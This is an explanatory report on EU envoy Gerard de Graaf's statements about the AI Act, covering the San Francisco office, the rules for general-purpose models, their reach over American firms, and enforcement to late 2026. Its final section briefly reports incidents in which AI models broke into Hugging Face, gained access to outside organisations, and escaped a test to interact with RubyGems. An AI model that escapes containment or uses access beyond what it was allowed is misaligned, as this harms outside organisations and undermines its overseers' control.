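# Gerard de Graaf, the EU's envoy in San Francisco, on the EU AI Act

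## Who is Gerard de Graaf, and why did the EU send him to San Francisco?

Gerard de Graaf is a Dutch official of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU). Since 1 September 2022 he has run the EU's office in San Francisco as Senior EU Envoy for Digital to the United States. The Commission drafts the EU's technology laws and enforces several of them. Many of the companies subject to these laws, including Google, Apple, Meta and OpenAI, have their headquarters within about an hour's drive of the office.

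His remarks on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, matter because they present the regulator's case to the companies it regulates. They are not binding, since the Commission makes its decisions in Brussels and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means.

### Three decades in the Commission

According to *Gerard de Graaf*, an official biography from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, he studied economic geography in Amsterdam and European economics and law in Leuven. He then worked for the Benelux Economic Union and for the Schengen secretariat on free movement within Europe, and joined the Commission in 1991. He started on public procurement, according to a shorter World Economic Forum profile, also titled *Gerard de Graaf*. From 1997 to 2001 he was trade counsellor at the Commission's delegation in Washington,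 where he dealt with financial services, procurement and technology.

He remembers the American companies of those years as sure that they answered only to their shareholders. He said so to the regulatory news service MLex a few weeks after he arrived in California, in an interview published as *EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech* (2022). He thought that scandals over personal data and the treatment of smaller firms, along with pressure from the companies' own employees, had since changed that attitude.

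His later posts in Brussels included the Commission's internal market department and DG CNECT, its digital policy department. At DG CNECT he was responsible at various times for telecommunications, copyright, cybersecurity and technical standards. He became known for his last job there, as a director responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the two platform laws that the EU adopted in 2022.

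The DSA governs how online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks to society. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess the risks their services create, give certain researchers access to data, and tell users more about how their recommendation systems work. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue.

The DMA is a competition law that lists what the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, must and must not do, so that the Commission doesn't have to prove an antitrust case each time. De Graaf told MLex that Apple, for example, would have to redesign its App Store so that iPhone owners could install apps from elsewhere. He expected ten to fifteen gatekeepers, including Chinese and European firms. The Commission's first list, in September 2023, named six companies, five of them American.

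Neither biography mentions the AI Act. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, de Graaf was a director in the department that drafted it, but he was in charge of the other two laws. It is fair to call him a well-placed advocate of the AI Act, not its author. His responsibility for the other two laws also explains why so much of what he said in his first two years in San Francisco was about platforms.

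### How the office came about

The EU traces the office to its 2021 summit with the United States, where the two sides promised closer cooperation on technology and set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. De Graaf co-chaired two of the forum's ten working groups. The member states' foreign ministers endorsed the plan for an office on 18 July 2022, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2022). (The office's own web page dates these conclusions to July 2021, which is when the ministers first discussed the subject at length.) In paragraph 24, the ministers welcomed the office as a way of building contacts "with authorities and stakeholders on the ground". They also listed the active promotion of the EU's "internal digital policies and regulations" among the purposes of digital diplomacy, so making the case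 for European law abroad was part of the brief from the beginning.

De Graaf gave a less formal account in an August 2023 interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, reproduced in Newsio's *This Dutchman moved to San Francisco a year ago to help tech* (2023). The EU had no formal presence in Silicon Valley after the 1990s, and de Graaf remarked, with some sarcasm, that somebody of "infinite wisdom" had decided to pull back just as the place was taking off. In his view, Brussels and the industry should have talked during the internet boom but never did.

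De Graaf's office is a diplomatic post, but the European Commission, which enforces the EU's technology laws, is responsible for at least part of its work. *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022), a press release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the office under the authority of the EU delegation in Washington. But when Alessandro Runci asked the EEAS for records of the office's meetings with American companies and lobby groups since October 2024, the EEAS passed the request to the Commission because it fell to the "European Commission's section" of the office.

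The office's listed tasks are to explain EU policy to companies, officials, academics and campaigners on the West Coast, and to report back to Brussels on technology and American policy debates. It explains EU policy mostly through a series of public events called "Brussels to the Bay". A session on 14 December 2023 covered the AI Act, five days after negotiators in Brussels settled the text. The EEAS's event list also includes a briefing on 22 March 2024 about the new AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

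Some of the work has little to do with regulation. *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (Zosia Wanat, 2023) described a pilot programme that introduced several EU-backed start-ups to Californian investors. All of the start-ups raised money.

The office has a small staff. De Graaf began with two people and had four by late September 2022. Wanat counted five in March 2023, and Euronews reported six in June 2024, with two more due that year. They moved into a corner of the Irish consulate, on the 23rd floor of a tower in the financial district. De Graaf told MLex in 2022 that this was temporary, but the office was still receiving guests on the same floor in May 2026, at an event listed in the EEAS's *President of the European Parliament Roberta Metsola in San Francisco* (2026).

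He still holds the post. He spoke as head of the office at San Francisco's Europe Day ceremony in May 2026, and the EEAS page for the office listed him on 25 November 2026.

### The quarrel over what the office is for

In the MLex interview, de Graaf said he had come to listen and clarify, not to police, enforce or "write fines". Techzine's *EU's Silicon Valley outpost braces for wave of lawsuits from big tech*, from the same autumn, reports that he rejected the role of Europe's "policeman on the ground". Both remarks concerned the DSA and the DMA. But he also told MLex that "we are in compliance mode", meaning that the debate over the merits of the two laws was over and companies should already be working out how to rebuild their software.

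Some observers focused on enforcement. Bill Echikson of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, wrote in September 2022 that de Graaf had moved to California to help enforce the two laws. The notes to POLITICO's podcast interview *The EU diplomat wooing and warning Silicon Valley* (2023) described the job as "part cop, part counselor, part hype man". Christian Borggreen of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a tech lobby group, reacted calmly. In comments published in the World Economic Forum's *Why the European Union is opening a Silicon Valley 'embassy'* (2022), he expected the office to help firms understand the coming rules.

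Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to de Graaf on 22 August 2023, three days before the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms. He charged that the EU had opened the San Francisco office mainly to establish "a regulatory enforcement bureau on U.S. soil" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023).

Cruz cited as evidence that the office opened six weeks after the EU's member states approved the DMA and four weeks before they approved the DSA. He also cited the EU's choice of the two laws' "chief architect and head cheerleader" to run it, and its recruitment of young Europeans with a passion for tech regulation instead of experienced diplomats. He put the most emphasis on a remark from July 2022, which he took from the news site Euractiv. De Graaf had said the EU's role was "to try and facilitate the implementation and the compliance" of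 American companies with European rules.

Cruz made seven requests and gave de Graaf two weeks, until 5 September. He wanted:

- an account of what the office had done to further the DSA and the DMA;
- names, dates and purposes for every visit to the office by federal officials, state officials or company representatives, and for every meeting its staff held with such people elsewhere;
- all of its communications with American companies and American governments about seven EU laws and policies, one of which was the AI Act, then still a draft.

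On the same day, Cruz wrote to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator. He accused her agency of "collusion with foreign governments", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Blasts FTC for Colluding With EU to Target American Businesses*. No reply from de Graaf or the delegation seems to be public. They were not obliged to reply, because a senator in the minority cannot issue subpoenas on his own, least of all to a foreign diplomatic mission.

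The two descriptions conflict less than their tone suggests. Both men describe the office as explaining European law to American companies so that the companies will comply with it. Cruz's evidence supports that description, but it does not show that the office opened a case, demanded a document or threatened a penalty. Officials in Brussels hold those powers, and de Graaf expected a team of roughly 100 there to enforce the two platform laws. Two of the supporting points are also weak. Cruz called San Francisco the only secondary office the EU had "ever" opened in a country where it already had a delegation, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's earlier presence in the region. And whatever the junior staff's background, de Graaf had already spent four years as a diplomat in Washington.

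De Graaf's own account is somewhat too modest, though. In the CNBC interview he recalled that one social media company, which he would not name, had one person in the region and had been unable to reassure him about how it would watch for disinformation before Poland's elections that October. In June 2024 he told Euronews that the EU had spoken to the platforms "at the highest level" before the European Parliament elections to remind them to behave responsibly, and that the visits had perhaps helped. A supervisor would raise the same matters, and the companies knew that de Graaf's old directorate would enforce the DSA. The office lacks the powers of an "enforcement bureau", but it has applied a good deal of informal pressure, which the EU's phrase "digital diplomacy" leaves out.

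The 2023 dispute was about platforms, and AI appeared only in one line of a request for documents. That changed late in 2024, when Cruz asked the US attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the law by trying to influence American AI policy without registering as foreign agents. His main target, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), was a British research centre. But he also cited the EU's San Francisco office as one of the ways Europeans were bringing their "efforts to control AI development" to the United States. The Trumpet, a religious magazine, reprinted that passage.

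### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, the law that Cruz had in mind by then, works differently from the two laws that de Graaf helped to write. Most of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

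High-risk uses are the next tier down. They are legal but carry the strictest requirements, and they include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in critical infrastructure or robot-assisted surgery. The rules for limited-risk systems mostly require disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into none of these categories, and the Act leaves it more or less alone.

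General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because the same model can draft a poem or screen a job applicant. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for them, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. It places duties on the company that provides the model, however customers use it, and extra duties on providers of the most capable models. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a critical analysis from a Washington think tank, Tanya Nagrath (2026) also separates rules for applications from rules for models, and notes that American firms are the EU's leading suppliers of both.

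The original timetable ran as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | The Parliament, then the member states, approve it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models start to apply |
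| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules start to apply, including those for most high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2027 | The rules for high-risk AI inside already regulated products, such as medical devices, start to apply |

In the August 2023 interview with CNBC, de Graaf said he hoped for an agreement on the AI Act by the end of that year, followed by a transition of "two years or a year and a half". The agreement came in December, and the final law set a two-year transition for most of its rules.

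In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of postponements and simplifications that delayed the main high-risk deadline by sixteen months (Markus Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026). The package also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with effect from December 2026. It did not change the date that mattered most to de Graaf's neighbours, 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over the companies that provide general-purpose models.

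## What has de Graaf said about the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI?

De Graaf often talks about the AI Act but has said fairly little about its rules for general-purpose models. His two most useful statements on them came in a CNBC interview in August 2023, while negotiators were still arguing over the text, and in testimony to a California State Assembly committee in February 2024, after they had settled it. Both times he explained why the rules were hard to write but said little about what they would require.

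### The CNBC interview

The August 2023 interview was mostly about the Digital Services Act. On AI, de Graaf said that six months earlier "our big concern was to legislate the handful of companies" with enough power and money to dominate the market. The article, which Newsio reposted, adds that people could now get powerful language models for free, so regulators had more than a few big firms to deal with.

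That second point is the reporter's loose paraphrase. A free chatbot still runs on one company's servers, and charging nothing doesn't make the company harder to regulate. The worry makes more sense if it was about open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. Meta had released one such model, Llama 2, the month before.

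De Graaf didn't claim to have an answer. He had been visiting Stanford and other universities to learn how transparent language models could be, how researchers might get access to them, and what data companies could give lawmakers.

De Graaf enjoyed the change in the industry's mood. He said that companies that had criticised European regulation for years were now asking, "Why is it taking you so long?" He told the same story in California six months later. It is weak evidence of support for the AI Act, since he named no company and a firm can want regulation without wanting this law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that his company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the draft, though he took this back within days.

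De Graaf's forecast that the transition would take a year and a half to two years was roughly right for general-purpose models, depending on which dates are used. Their providers' duties began one year after the Act entered into force and just under twenty months after the deal of December 2023. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, or August 2027 for models already on the market, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

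A later forecast was less accurate. In February 2024 he expected the EU to adopt the Act in mid-April and start applying it by early May. Final approval came in late May, and even if by applying he meant entry into force, that came only in August.

### What he told California's legislators

De Graaf's fullest statement on the rules for general-purpose AI is his testimony of 27 February 2024, which the news organisation CalMatters published in the transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He introduced himself by saying he had worked in Brussels on the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA, but he did not say what his role in the AI Act had been.

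In his prepared remarks, de Graaf presented the Act as a product safety law. He said Europeans expect a lawnmower or dishwasher to be safe when it goes on sale, and the EU wanted the same for AI. "We also do not regulate the technology as such," he said, only particular uses, which he put at 10% or 15% of AI. In the slides for the talk, de Graaf (2024) used nearly the same words: "Govern the use of AI, not the technology as such".

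This is a fair description of the Commission's 2021 proposal, but it leaves out the chapter on general-purpose AI, which negotiators had agreed on eleven weeks before the hearing. The strictest duties in that chapter usually depend on a technical property, the amount of computation used in training. In their guide to the Act for American lawyers, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) also start from product safety, but note that the provisions on general-purpose AI came later and "depart from this framework". In fairness, the committee had invited de Graaf to explain how the EU defines an AI system, and the Act defines general-purpose models separately.

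De Graaf explained why the Act needed another chapter when Buffy Wicks, an assemblymember from Oakland, asked about the EU's talks with industry. He said ChatGPT had come out during the negotiations, which raised the question of whether the existing framework could cover generative AI. The EU added "a specific chapter", which meant "expanding the legal text whilst we were negotiating it".

This account is broadly right but slightly overstates ChatGPT's role. The member states were already working on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release made the issue urgent, and they included provisions on it in their joint position of 6 December 2022, six days after the release. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models, so the final chapter was also a compromise between governments. De Graaf did not discuss any of this or say whether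 he thought a separate chapter was the right solution.

De Graaf told the committee that OpenAI and Anthropic (the transcript has "Tropic") "will be regulated by the EU AI Act" and would therefore welcome similar rules in America. He also said that hiring experts for the new AI Office was "a huge challenge" because private companies pay much more.

### The duties of every provider

The chapter requires four things of any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market:

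- It must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request.
- It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do, in enough detail for them to meet their own obligations.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs by rights holders who don't want their work used for training.
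- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The information that model developers must give other companies connects these rules with the rest of the Act. For example, a small firm that builds software for sorting job applications on top of another company's model is responsible for a high-risk use, but only the model's developer knows how the model was trained and where it tends to fail. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) examines how duties are divided among the companies that make a model, fine-tune it, build it into products and use those products.

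Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) counted 25 requirements in the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. Most oblige developers to disclose information to the government or to firms further down the supply chain. The few more substantial requirements depend on whether the model poses systemic risk.

### A model just above the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiply by six.

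Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 120 billion × 15 trillion = 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is 8% over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which it may well know from its own plans before training ends. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has duties beyond the four basic ones. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, reporting serious incidents to the Commission, and protecting it against theft and misuse.

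If the developer stops at 13 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.4 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies. The Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users, but it has to make that decision itself. Customers might hardly notice a difference between the two models.

Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley who testified to the committee shortly before de Graaf, criticized an American executive order for using computing power as a proxy for risk. She predicted that companies would stay below the order's limit, and said the field was moving towards models that did more with less computation. She preferred to regulate by area of use, and praised the AI Act for doing so. Her objection applies equally to the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, which also use computing power as a proxy for risk.

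At first, the threshold covered roughly the companies that had worried de Graaf. In August 2024, Stanford CRFM cited estimates that only eight models exceeded it.

### Do the rules for open models answer his worry?

Open models get a partial exemption unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The provider then doesn't have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

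Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not meet these conditions if it requires some users to seek separate permission because of their size. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama, one of the best-known families of "open" models, probably falls outside the exemption.

All this helps small developers who share their work, but it does much less to solve the problem from the CNBC interview of how to regulate a technology once many people have copies of it. The Act mostly avoids that problem. It puts the heavy duties on the few developers above the threshold and relies on the rules for high-risk uses to catch businesses that build something dangerous from a smaller model. That should work tolerably well for a company selling recruitment software, which has an address and customers, but it won't do much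 about an anonymous person who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it for fraud.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who spoke after de Graaf at the Sacramento hearing, said legislators could regulate all they wanted, but 17-year-olds outside the United States "don't care about your regulation". He suggested putting pressure on the payment and hosting companies that keep harmful services running.

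The general-purpose chapter doesn't cover most people who alter a model either. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat them as providers only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model in the example, that would be 3.6 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The developer of an open model above the threshold can test it before release but can't recall or repair the copies afterwards. De Graaf's 2023 worry was reasonable, and I think the Act leaves most of it unresolved.

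### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the July 2025 code of practice explains them in more detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it a "compliance tool" for the world's first binding requirements on model documentation, safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments.

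Its transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the documentation. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect machine-readable opt-outs and not to get around paywalls when they collect web pages. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer in the example would have to examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would send the AI Office a report before releasing the model and report the most serious incidents within days.

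Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the Act. A guest on Tech Policy Press' podcast *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* still expected the code to "set the regulatory benchmark."

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the American companies that had signed the code by early August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

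De Graaf's view of the code is hard to find. His office held a session on it in San Francisco after California's governor signed the state's own law on advanced models, SB 53, in September 2025. EEAS's *Brussels to the Bay* lists the speakers, who included Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who had helped lead the drafting of the code, and Lauro Langosco of the AI Office. One of de Graaf's staff moderated, but he is not listed as a speaker. *Beyond the Myth* (2025), an announcement by Commonwealth Club World Affairs of California, lists him on a panel about AI regulation on 6 October 2025 but includes none of his remarks. He discussed "advanced AI models" with Californian legislators in the spring of 2024, according to a CalMatters article in the Piedmont Exedra, but the article doesn't report what he said about them.

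### How far the Digital Services Act is a template

De Graaf compared the AI Act's method to that of product safety law, and the influence he hoped it would have abroad to that of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He helped to write the DSA, but he didn't call it the model for regulating AI when he spoke to CNBC or in Sacramento. In the CNBC interview, he defended the DSA's transparency rules by saying "there's a lot we don't know" about how platforms moderate content. His questions at Stanford about access to language models had a similar purpose, but he didn't draw the connection.

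The texts of the two laws do have a good deal in common.

| | DSA: the largest platforms | AI Act: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Models above 10^25 training operations, or that the Commission designates |
| Risk | Assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to elections or health | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the model |
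| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | No yearly audit; the code provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Researchers | Approved researchers can obtain data | No comparable right |
| Public information | Risk and audit reports, and how recommendation systems work | Summary of training content; most other documentation stays with the AI Office |

Both laws require a company to look for the risks its own product creates and to answer to the Commission for how it deals with them. According to the AI Act's preamble, if a very large platform builds a model into its service, the platform's risk work under the DSA normally counts for the AI Act as well, unless the model creates serious risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

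The comparison is weakest on access for researchers, the subject of de Graaf's visit to Stanford. Under the DSA, a national regulator approves the researchers and the platform must then hand over the data. The AI Act has a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office, but it gives outside researchers no similar right to data. Companies that sign the code do promise some evaluators free access to their models, under criteria the companies write themselves.

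The thresholds also measure different things. A platform with 45 million users already affects many people, while a model can cross the computing threshold before anyone outside the company has tried it. Regulators can examine what a platform recommended or took down last year, but with a new model they often have to judge harm that hasn't happened, using immature tests. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, points to the uncertainties in benchmarking, and RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the standards for identifying risk in both Europe and America as "inchoate".

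## Does the AI Act reach American developers, and how will it be enforced?

De Graaf has argued that the DSA and the DMA are not extraterritorial because they apply only to activities within the EU's single market. He said this in EU Cyber Direct's *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, an undated interview whose references place it between autumn 2022 and mid-2023. He also denied that the EU was singling out American companies, since European and Chinese companies would have to comply too.

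The AI Act was still a draft at the time, and he doesn't seem to have repeated the claim later. Some American critics say the opposite. The Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank, called the Act "An Extraterritorial Incursion on Americans' Inalienable Rights" in the title of a 2025 study, according to Architecture & Governance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*.

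### Which companies the Act covers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Online access counts, even if it is free. This part of the Act fits de Graaf's description well enough, since a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, just as a Dutch exporter to America has to meet American standards.

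Another clause goes further and covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, gives the example of an employer outside the EU that uses AI to screen candidates living in the EU. That employer may never have sold anything in Europe. According to the Act's preamble, the clause is meant to prevent evasion, since a European firm could otherwise send its data abroad, have a system there do the high-risk work, and bring back the result. The preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which is narrower than the wording of the clause, and the courts have not yet settled which reading is right.

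The output clause applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models as such. Whether the Act reaches the model developers near de Graaf's office therefore depends mainly on whether they put their models on the European market.

### A developer in California

A Palo Alto company that trains a large model in the United States comes under the Act when it sells access to customers in Germany. It must meet the duties for general-purpose models and, as King & Spalding (2025) note, appoint a representative in the EU.

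Some of these duties, most clearly those on copyright, concern what the company did in America before its first German customer signed up. Suppose the developer copied a Danish newspaper's archive onto servers in Nevada although the newspaper had opted out. EU copyright law doesn't ordinarily govern copying in Nevada, and an American court might consider it fair use. But according to the AI Act's preamble, anyone who places a model on the EU market should respect EU copyright rules "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. The stated aim is to prevent companies from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

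This claim, made in the Act's preamble, is its most ambitious over conduct abroad and perhaps its weakest legally. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. The article only requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a court could decide that this law doesn't apply to activity on servers in Nevada.

An American developer can avoid the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by keeping its models off the EU market. If the developer clearly rules out use in the EU and a customer still builds the model into a product for the EU, the customer counts as the model's provider under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

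De Graaf is right that access to the European market triggers the AI Act's rules for models, but wrong about what those rules regulate. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this kind of rule "territorial extension", meaning that a link to the EU triggers the law, which then takes account of conduct outside the EU. But the law firm King & Spalding and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) simply call the Act extraterritorial.

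His other point, that the EU doesn't single out Americans, is better supported. The Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The strictest duties do fall largely on American companies, but that is because they have trained so many of the largest models.

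### OpenAI's request to California

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to places where EU law doesn't apply, because companies adopt them worldwide or other governments copy them. In the EU Cyber Direct interview, de Graaf compared it to a "California effect" within the United States, where many states follow California's lead.

OpenAI gave an odd example of the Brussels effect in August 2025. Its head of global affairs wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to treat developers of the most advanced models as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Lehane wrote that the code already imposed duties similar to many that California was considering. No European law required OpenAI to make this request, which was very good publicity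 for the EU.

But under the letter's proposal, a safety agreement with a relevant American federal agency would also suffice, and OpenAI already had one. In its public summary (OpenAI, 2025), the company presented the request as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds called the request "regulatory arbitrage" aimed at SB 53, then a pending California bill. The critic has a point, since OpenAI was using a voluntary European code to argue for an exemption from a binding American law. The final law has no exemption for companies that sign the EU code.

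Companies can also treat Europe differently from other markets. For example, the licences for some of Meta's Llama models that handle both images and text don't give people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. In such cases, European law affects what Europeans can get without changing the product elsewhere.

### Dialogue first, lawsuits expected

In the autumn of 2022, de Graaf told MLex that talks with companies about how to comply with the DSA and the DMA couldn't wait until the rules took effect about a year later. He said he wanted "a constructive relationship, not an adversarial relationship".

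He still expected lawsuits. "We're not naïve," he told Bloomberg that October, in an interview The Star reprinted as *EU’s digital diplomat to Silicon Valley braces for tech lawsuits*. "There will be litigation." According to Techzine's account of the interview, he hoped legal challenges would be the exception. He told MLex that a challenge to the two laws' basis in the EU treaties was "very, very unlikely" to succeed, and that the rules would stay in force while the court considered it.

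Some of the first lawsuits came from companies outside America. In 2023 Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its designation as a very large platform under the DSA, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, challenged its gatekeeper status under the DMA. Both lost in the EU's General Court. The AI Act rests mainly on the same treaty article as those two laws, so a challenge to its legal basis would probably be about as hard to win. It is much harder to predict the outcome of disputes over what the Act's new and rather vague duties require.

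De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that his office was "not a sheriff outpost enforcing the DSA and DMA", though it would support the departments in Brussels that enforce them.

The European Commission's *Job Description Form* (2024), for a vacancy from August that year, describes an AI policy officer who would work in San Francisco under the head of the EU's office there. The officer would support the AI Office in its "oversight/supervisory work" and monitor developments relevant to whether companies that provide or use generative AI comply with the Act. *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*, an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited the vacancy as evidence of a plan to "shackle American firms" and quoted de Graaf as saying that "the name of the game is compliance".

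The job ties the San Francisco office to the supervisor in Brussels, though it carries no power to demand a document or impose a fine, and "shackle" is too strong a word for it. What the officer learns in informal conversations in Palo Alto may reach the people who decide whether to question a company formally, and companies would be wise to assume it will. The notice supports the complaint in Senator Cruz's 2023 letter better than most of the evidence he cited. It also goes beyond the public description in the EEAS's *Office Support Agent (San Francisco office of the Delegation)*, which mentions reporting on the digital economy and helping with local contacts.

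### Who enforces the rules, and with what powers

The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office therefore oversees both ChatGPT and the model behind it.

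Others can prompt the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains that national authorities can ask the Commission to enforce the rules, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the Act's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and require its provider to comply with the rules or reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The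 3% maximum is half the percentage allowed under the DSA.

The Act allows regulators to talk first, as de Graaf prefers. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding information or ordering changes. If the company then offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and may close the matter.

Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

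### The first four months

Dialogue had already shown its limits by May 2026. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not reached the subject of access, according to The Star's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Commission could do little until its powers began in August. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it would then make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

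In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI development platform Hugging Face during security testing. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers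 had received no safety questions because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. De Graaf had similarly promised platforms that talking to the regulator early would spare them some paperwork.

Such requests are only a preliminary step before any formal investigation (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026). But the Commission's language soon hardened. On 11 September Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The reporting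 duty was already in force then, but the Commission could not yet punish breaches.

By mid-October the EU was looking into both companies' incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November it sent them more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it had announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

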